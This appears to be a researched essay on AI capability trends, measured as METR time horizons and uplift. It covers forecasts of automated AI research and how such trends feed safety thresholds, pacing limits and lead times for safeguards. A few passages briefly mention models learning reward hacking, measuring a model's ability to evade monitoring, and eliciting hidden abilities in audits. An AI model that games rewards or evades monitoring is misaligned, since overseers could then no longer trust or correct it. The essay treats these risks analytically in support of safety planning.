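METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that AI sped developers up, whereas the first trial had found a slowdown. Developers from the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits needed 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). But some developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back tasks they particularly wanted to do with it. METR therefore considered the results unreliable and thought the true speed-up was probably larger.

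This makes the slope hard to measure by experiment. As AI gets more useful, fewer people will accept random assignment that may require them to work without it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to another approach, in which researchers estimate time savings from the transcripts of coding agents. These estimates need no control group, but someone must judge how long the work would have taken without AI.

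In another study, from March 2026, METR examined whether code that passes a benchmark's tests is good enough to use. Maintainers of open-source projects reviewed changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistent reviewing. Code that passes can still be badly organised, break something the tests don't cover, or depart from a project's conventions.

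Requiring a maintainer's approval lowers the level of the trend, and lowers it a lot at high success rates. If maintainers reject half of the passing changes at every task length, an agent that passes every test still succeeds only half the time. The study also found that approval rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR regarded this as weaker evidence. It is one of the few direct measurements that point towards a shallower slope.

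### Text tasks across many occupations

Most of this evidence comes from software, where AI companies have concentrated their training. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., April 2026) covers a much wider range of work, using more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations and over 17,000 evaluations from people who do those jobs.

They estimated that in the second quarter of 2024, AI succeeded at about half of tasks that take people three to four hours, and that by the third quarter of 2025 it succeeded at about 65%. These levels are much higher than METR's for the same period. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of only two to three and a half hours on METR's task suites. So AI doesn't always do worse on tasks from real occupations than on a benchmark. However, they counted output of minimally sufficient quality as a success, and they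 excluded any work that couldn't be done with text alone.

The improvement was broad but gradual. The log-odds of success rose by about 0.5 a year, compared with 1.8 a year for OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks. If that rate continued, success would reach about 92% by mid-2029, within the 80% to 95% range that Mertens and colleagues project for most text tasks.

The success rate in their data fell only slowly as tasks got longer. On such a flat curve, a small gain in success moves the 50% point a long way, so the horizon can grow quickly even though workers see only modest improvement. Modest improvement therefore does not by itself imply a slower doubling time. For these jobs, the success rate at a fixed length describes progress better than the horizon does.

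### Work that needs judgement

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence. It describes some odd attempts to measure the gap, including vending-machine simulators and a real café where AI managers have to handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

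The November 2026 tasks from Kinniment and colleagues tested judgement more directly. Models designed no useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation means choosing what is worth measuring as well as writing working code, and no program can grade that choice. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and said that understanding these abilities will take much more work.

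Research projects have shown a similar weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The Rundown AI reports that researchers at OpenAI also complained about agents' judgement, and that they sampled some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited those to people. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out soon afterwards. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that agents can begin to contribute to research ideas.

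Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A growing difference in success rates can appear even when both kinds of ability improve equally fast. Take an invented case in which open-ended work is five doublings behind and both kinds gain two units of log-odds:

| | Checkable work | Open-ended work | Difference |
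|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 27% | 2% | 25 points |
| After | 73% | 12% | 61 points |

The gap more than doubles although the delay stays the same, and it will close again once success on checkable work nears 100%. To show that models improve more slowly at open-ended work, researchers would have to give the same judgement tasks to successive models and find that the delay was growing. METR's result on evaluation design can't show this yet, because a score of zero doesn't measure how close the models came to succeeding.

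Narayanan has a separate reason to doubt that better task performance will speed up research. He argues that even when AI can do every task that someone can specify, people will still have to do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release products moderately faster, but the benefit to users remains unclear. METR's judgement that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against the idea that such work tightly limits progress there, although outsiders can't see the material behind that judgement.

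If Narayanan is right, an agent's time horizon on delegated tasks could keep doubling while a company's output rose much more slowly. OpenAI's figures for two-to-eight-hour tasks would not show this, because they cover only what happens after a researcher has decided what to delegate. OpenAI reported in its September post that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced.

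## Dated forecasts: how crossing dates are computed and how they have fared

A crossing date is the date on which an extended trend line reaches a chosen threshold. If an agent has a horizon of h₀ on date t₀, and the horizon doubles every D days, the line reaches a threshold H on:

crossing date = t₀ + D · log₂(H / h₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the starting horizon and the threshold. The arithmetic is easy, but the forecaster has to choose almost all of the inputs.

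### When an agent reaches a month of work

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. A work-month of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, which is 31.3 times as long, or 4.97 doublings. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196.5 days, those doublings take 976 days and end in late July 2028. METR's faster rates, from trends that start in 2023 or 2024, give much earlier dates:

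| Threshold | Doublings needed | 196.5 days (since 2019) | 130.8 days (since 2023) | 88.6 days (since 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 2.91 | mid-June 2027 | early December 2026 | early August 2026 |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 4.97 | late July 2028 | early September 2027 | early February 2027 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 8.55 | early July 2030 | mid-December 2028 | late December 2027 |

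The choice of growth rate moves the crossing date for the work-month by almost 18 months and for the work-year by two and a half years, because any error in the doubling time is added once for each remaining doubling.

An error in the starting horizon shifts every crossing date by the same amount. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so a work-month could be 5.88 doublings away at the low end or 3.78 at the high end. At the middle rate, the crossing would come in early January 2028 or early April 2027.

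Requiring higher reliability also delays the date. An 80% horizon is typically about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which adds 2.3 doublings. At the middle rate, the model's successors would reach a work-month at 80% success in early July 2028, ten months later than at 50%. This assumes the two horizons grow at the same rate. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the gap between them had begun to widen, and if that continues, the delay will be longer.

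Using the slowest rate, the lowest starting estimate and an 80% success rate moves the work-month to late April 2030. Using the fastest rate, the highest starting estimate and a 50% success rate puts it in late October 2026, but the best horizons METR reported in November were only about a working week.

### Superexponential models

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. In a superexponential model, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the one before, n doublings take:

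T · (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = T · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

When r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total time never exceeds T/(1 − r). With T = 4 months and r = 0.9, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The horizon doubles 6.6 times in the first 20 months, another 15 times in the next 16, and infinitely many times in the last four.

Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 lengthens the first four doublings from 13.8 months to 14.8, but it doubles the time until the horizon becomes infinite, from 40 months to 80.

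The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumes that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Such a system would have an infinite horizon, so the trend has to turn upwards at some point.

Cotra gives a more concrete reason to think that going from month-long to year-long tasks could be easier than going from hour-long to day-long ones. Nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging task among several people, but a month-long project divides fairly well, and a project that takes years almost always should be divided. If long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

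### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a year in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence. The timelines model behind it gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for the arrival of a "superhuman coder". Its main measured input was METR's horizons, but the forecasters had to judge the horizon a superhuman coder would need, the chance that growth would be superexponential, and how much AI would speed up its own development along the way.

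The AI 2027 scenario describes faster progress than most of its writers expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year. The co-author suggested reading AI 2027 as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, took the model apart. titotal is a computational physicist, and much of the critique concerns the superexponential curve. One odd property of such curves is easy to check. With T = 4 months and r = 0.9, an agent with a one-hour horizon reaches a work-month in 22 months. An agent with a one-second horizon, 3,600 times shorter, gets there only 13 months later. With a constant four-month doubling time, the difference would be 47 months. Once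 a forecaster has chosen T and r, the measured horizon has surprisingly little influence on the date.

*AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland released an updated model shortly before the critique appeared. titotal thought that it addressed some of the objections but that most still applied. Lifland replied by defending the publication of the least bad model available, arguing that it shows readers where the estimates come from and gives others something to criticise and improve.

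Another reader, in *The practical value of flawed models*, had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code, because the curve looked suspicious. That reader still defended using flawed models. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model has to match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places. That is a fair point about small mismatches, but it doesn't answer the objection to the curve, which is that the forecasters' assumptions determine most of the result.

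### The AI Futures Model

The same group released a new model in December 2025. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's whole coding staff. The model relates METR's time horizon to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculates when effective compute will be high enough to reach it. The model allows for slowing growth in compute and staff, for AI speeding up research, and for later doublings of the time horizon being easier or harder than earlier ones.

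Forecasters have measurements of past horizons and past compute, but they rely on judgment to set the required horizon, the change in difficulty from one doubling to the next, and the rate at which AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The AI Futures Project describes the parameters without data behind them as intuitive guesses.

The new model put the superhuman coder in 2032, instead of 2027 or 2028. Most of this change came from modelling AI's effect on research speed differently, rather than from new observations. By comparison, the uncertainty in Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon shifted the forecast date for a one-work-month horizon by nine months. Lifland then moved the model's forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes, and gave a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th percentile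 of 2085.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It moved partly because Kokotajlo now thought an 80% horizon of one year would be enough, rather than three. The lower threshold requires 1.6 fewer doublings, or about six months less at a four-month doubling time. No benchmark result could have settled which threshold was right.

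In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published a model that METR describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It forecasts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by around 2032. Forecasters can base the model's input for compute growth on data, but they have to use judgement to estimate the share of research that AI already does, because nobody measures it directly. The simplified model still needs such assumptions, but it makes it easier to see which ones determine the date.

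### Replacing the horizon with speed-up

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had come to see "huge weaknesses" in basing the forecast on time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The group added two measures: the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It gave uplift the most weight.

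The simplest version of the uplift forecast assumes that the extra speed due to AI, which is u − 1 if u is the uplift, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated its three inputs: present uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of u − 1 at five months. The extra speed has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

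The present uplift of 2 is a compromise between very different estimates. METR's trials with developers suggested 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low. Anthropic's employees estimated their uplift at 4. With Kokotajlo's other two inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 puts the Automated Coder 44 months away, and an uplift of 4 puts it 13 months away.

The doubling time is no more certain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed (uplift minus 1) grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The forecasters raised the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the model in the second survey was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo raised it to five months, partly in deference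 to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

The group found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI. It expected slower growth from then on, and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first had an Automated Coder.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because the same people chose the parameters for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have favored their existing views without noticing.

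### The November 2026 medians

The forecasts changed sharply three months later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's assessment of Anthropic in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the group's most aggressive distribution had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

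All the forecasters in the group now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

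| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift that staff report, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

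The measured inputs all come from one company, Anthropic. They are its models' recent scores, its staff's reports and its record of automated tasks. The estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration is a judgement, as is the conversion from benchmark scores to research taste.

February 2027 is the least convincing of these dates. To get it, the forecasters ran the existing model many times and discarded every run that didn't match the observed speed-up. The model had given that speed-up only a 4% chance, so the forecast depends on a small and unusual set of runs. Such an unlikely result may also mean the model is wrong, in which case the remaining runs are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

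Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also wonders why forecasters needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been saying for months, and warns that small changes in acceleration can greatly shift the dates.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to a different step. METR's report is about AI that automates AI research. Sceptics have long argued that such an AI would still need data from other fields before it could match experts there, and the report offers no evidence on this. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments could be driving much of the acceleration, which METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out. If so, the acceleration is weaker evidence of how close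 AI is to replacing researchers. This objection seems right about the 35 to 65% forecast for all white-collar work, but it is weaker against the forecast for AI research itself.

### Forecasts of progress in 2025

Forecasters who expected fast progress in 2025 mostly overestimated it. Greenblatt had seen "reasonably compelling arguments" for very fast progress, which could have meant an eight-hour 50% horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of that. METR's estimates first passed eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about six months later than that scenario.

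*AI 2027* had similar misses. A graph that accompanied it showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August, so the horizon would have had to double every six or seven weeks to reach four hours in time. A commenter in tdko's thread called GPT-5's result strong evidence against the superexponential model. The graph turned out to contain an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the graphed curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model they had meant to show. The corrected comparison is fair to the model, but anyone who relied on the published graph still got a forecast that was much too fast.

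They graded the scenario's other numbers in the same way, by dividing actual progress by predicted progress. The aggregate was about 65%, which means that a year of progress in the scenario took about 18 months in reality. The parts differed a lot:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best model scored 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
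- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- AI sped up research much less than predicted, mostly because the forecasters had overestimated the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was at only 17% of its predicted level. Uplift matters most to the scenario because everything after early 2027 depends on it, so an average that gives it no special weight makes the forecast look more accurate than it should.

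By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70 to 90%. Faster progress in 2026 may partly explain the higher grade, but the group had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. It judged the scenario's section on mid-2026 "more of a miss" because China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort.

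A pace of 70 to 90% is quite good for a scenario that one co-author described as faster than four-fifths of the possibilities. One would also expect it if the team's slower medians were about right. The grade doesn't test the scenario's central claim, that automated research leads to superintelligence within a year, because the scenario sets those events in 2027.

### Forecasts of progress in 2026

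In 2026 the errors went the other way. Cotra's January forecast was too low, though not a bad one. Its median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. According to Faisal, the best horizons in METR's November results were about a working week. Forty hours is 0.7 doublings above Cotra's median and at the 80th percentile, with a month still to go.

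Cotra had abandoned the January forecast by March. METR's suite contained 19 software tasks estimated at more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Getting there from 40 hours would take another 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the latest rate. Unless the newest models are far ahead of those in METR's November results, the January forecast was too low and the March one too high.

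A mechanical forecast does about as well. Extending the three METR trends from Claude Opus 4.5 to 20 November 2026 gives these horizons:

| Trend | Predicted horizon | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (196.5 days) | 19 hours | about 40 hours |
| Since 2023 (130.8 days) | 36 hours | about 40 hours |
| Since 2024 (88.6 days) | 90 hours | about 40 hours |

The trend since 2023 comes closest, and the most recent trend overshoots by more than a factor of two. This is a single comparison across two task suites, and most of the human times are estimates. If the true horizon were 80 hours, the fastest trend would have come closest.

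In October 2026, *The Customer Is the Builder* found a doubling time of about 129 days, using models released since 2023. It also said in advance that a lengthening doubling time would count against continued growth. METR's figure, published a few weeks later, was shorter, at 3.6 months (about 110 days). The test is good in principle, but the trend had only a few weeks in which to fail it.

Most other forecasters expected slower progress than Cotra did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by AI experts, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they expected in six months tended to take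 six to 18 months.

Most forecasters expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached it in April. Todd's own forecast of six hours looked on track in October. Almost everyone underestimated progress in mathematics by a wide margin. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but the best score was 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

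Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread the scores on hard benchmarks. On a curve with steady logarithmic progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, so scores can seem stuck for a long time and then rise quickly.

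Overconfidence in the other direction persists. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. METR's figure of about a week doesn't refute this forecast, because METR's suite covers a different mix of tasks. No comparable series exists for scoring the forecast.

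### Do the errors lean one way?

Older forecasts tend to predict slow progress, with exceptions. Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the computation needed to train an AI as capable as the human brain, gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence. A later model by Tom Davidson gave 2040, but compute and algorithms improved faster than he assumed, and updating those inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. By contrast, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that such AI would arrive in 2010. The AI Futures Project considers the record of compute-based forecasts surprisingly good, but because artificial general intelligence hasn't arrived, it is comparing them with what other people expected at the time.

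Whether recent forecasts were too high or too low depends on the year and on who made them. Bullish forecasters overestimated benchmark progress in 2025, while most people underestimated progress in 2026. Errors were mixed even within 2025. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, forecasters expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year and the result was 81%, but they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

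These forecasts provide far fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Cotra, Todd, the superforecasters and the AI Futures Project all underestimated progress in 2026, largely because the same few models from the same few companies were better than expected, so their errors amount to nearly one observation. The 2025 misses on time horizons similarly depend on how good GPT-5 and its rivals turned out to be. A forecaster who responded to 2025 by moving every date later would have done worse in 2026, and the evidence for now moving every date earlier also comes from only a few models.

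Several of the scores also come from the people who made the forecasts. They published their reasoning and corrected their errors openly, but they chose which predictions to count and how to average them.

The next dates are early February 2027, when the trend since 2024 predicts a work-month horizon, and early September 2027, when the trend since 2023 predicts one. An error of a factor of four in the length of the longest tasks would shift the measured crossing by about seven months, as much as the gap between the two dates, so METR would need better-timed tasks to tell which trend was right. The forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher will be even harder to score. They apply only if nobody deliberately slows development, so if a company delays a model and the date passes, the forecasters could reasonably say the condition wasn't met.

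## Using trends to set safety limits and lead times

Safeguards can take longer to build than the next model does. A company that wants to protect its models from theft, monitor its agents or block misuse has to start before it has the model that needs these safeguards. Some developers therefore publish safety frameworks that specify which capabilities would be intolerable without safeguards. One example, from a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is helping people with basic technical training create and use biological or chemical weapons.

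Evaluators also have to allow for future progress, because a test result has to hold until the next test. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5 as a step towards assessing the risk from near-future models as well as from GPT-5. METR's later task suite put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes. From that starting point, a seven-month doubling time predicts a horizon of about six and a half hours for the best model six months later, and a 3.6-month doubling time predicts about eleven. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months later, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The interval around that estimate included both predictions, but a safety buffer based on the long-run trend of seven-month doublings would probably have been too small.

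### How much time a margin leaves

The calculation used to estimate crossing dates also gives the time left before a system reaches a danger level. A system at a quarter of that level has two doublings left, which take 14 months at a seven-month doubling time and about seven months at a 3.6-month doubling time. The best models in METR's November results can do tasks of about 40 hours, roughly a quarter of a 167-hour work-month. RAND's example of a trigger, software projects of several weeks, is in the same range as a work-month, though nobody has shown that danger begins there.

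A planner can also work backwards from the time a safeguard takes to build. Work has to start while the best model is still below the danger level by a factor of 2^(L/D), where L is the building time and D the doubling time:

| Building time | Factor at a 7-month doubling time | Factor at a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |
| 24 months | 11 | 102 |

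If the danger level is a horizon of one work-month, a security upgrade that takes a year has to start by the time horizons reach 51 hours on the slower trend, or 17 hours on the faster one. Horizons are already at 40 hours, so a company that starts now would finish in time on the slower trend but almost five months late on the faster one.

The margin may also be smaller than it looks. If the measured horizon is off by a factor of two in either direction, one to three doublings remain, which would take 3.6 to 11 months at the faster rate. A 50% success rate may also be the wrong standard for misuse. On a METR curve with a typical slope of 0.6, a model four times below the danger level succeeds on 23% of danger-level tasks. That is too unreliable for most employers, but an attacker may be able to keep trying. Five independent attempts would give a 73% chance of at least one success, though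 real attempts aren't independent, so the actual chance is lower. If a one-in-five chance of success is enough to do serious harm, this model has no margin left.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

A company can base a threshold on the slope of a trend instead of its level. Anthropic does this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to model capabilities. In the version Cotra describes, in force since July 2026, the threshold is met when the pace of progress has doubled or is expected to double, and AI rather than extra compute is a plausible cause.

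Anthropic can use a threshold based on the pace of progress without knowing which time horizon or index score is dangerous. But a change in pace takes time to detect. Anthropic's capability index had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. If that pace doubled, the models would be only about 8 points above the old trend line after six months, about as much as Claude Mythos Preview gained over an earlier model in a single release. Because the threshold also counts an expected doubling, Anthropic can act on internal evidence before the benchmarks confirm the change.

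Cotra also argues that research has to change a great deal before a company reaches the threshold. Progress comes from better algorithms and more compute, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Experiments also need compute. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress therefore rises only with the square root of labour, and a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because each further improvement is harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, companies would reach the threshold too late for it to serve well as an early warning.

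Anthropic applied the threshold in its August 2026 Risk Report. The public version stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products, and that AI made internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (summarized in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

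METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already had.

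Neither Anthropic nor METR can measure precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's estimate, based on benchmark scores, had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's public sentence was therefore defensible, but it still gave readers the wrong impression. A better rule would be to act once the interval includes the threshold, or once the company finds it plausible that it has crossed the threshold. Either rule would have applied by August or soon after.

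### Limits based on training loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use it to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Companies would set "common limits", using loss alongside other metrics. No company would train past a limit before it had met a specific goal for how well it can interpret and oversee what its models do.

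Loss has some advantages for setting limits. It doesn't reach 100% and stop being informative, as a benchmark score does, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI's loss has also fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, so a limit would apply to a measure that is changing quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports common limits.

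Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists the losses of some OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
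| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have allowed o3 but blocked GPT-4.5, which is less capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If OpenAI had adopted GPT-4's loss as a limit in 2023, it could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025.

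Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a limit might slow progress. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace. A 3.6-month doubling time would become about seven months, and capability at a quarter of a danger level would reach it in about 14 months instead of seven, which would be a useful gain. But Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to those companies, especially if they respond by putting more effort into later training.

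Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure by making their models look worse at prediction, since the limit forbids a loss that is too low. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its measured loss is infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it splits text into tokens or trained its model to predict several tokens at a time. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

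The third objection is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaces. Kaplan's concern seems reasonable, given how often models learn reward hacking. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to scale up reinforcement learning, so it is hard to know how much further a limit would push them.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also keep improving their training methods while the limit was in force. Capabilities could then catch up very quickly once the limit was lifted or broken. OpenAI's steep fall in loss may be an example, if gw is right that it came from two years of postponed improvements. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because they think the benefit of the extra time outweighs the drawbacks of the later catch-up. They would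 prefer it to include restrictions on algorithmic research and third-party enforcement, which Pachocki doesn't specify.

A common limit also requires a common test, but OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared set of texts. Choosing the limit itself would be much harder. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

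Kaplan would rather combine several measures, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose an alternative that avoids measuring capability. Companies would limit the share of their computing power they use to make models more capable, and auditors would verify how they use it. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Auditors can count chips more easily than they can measure ability, but they would still have to decide which work counts as improving capabilities.

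### What a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The main assumption is that research continues during the delay, so the postponed training run can use whatever researchers discover in the meantime, and the company loses little except the new model's help with research. As a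 hypothetical example, if the new model would have made research 5% faster, the company would lose about two days of progress by going without it for 42 days.

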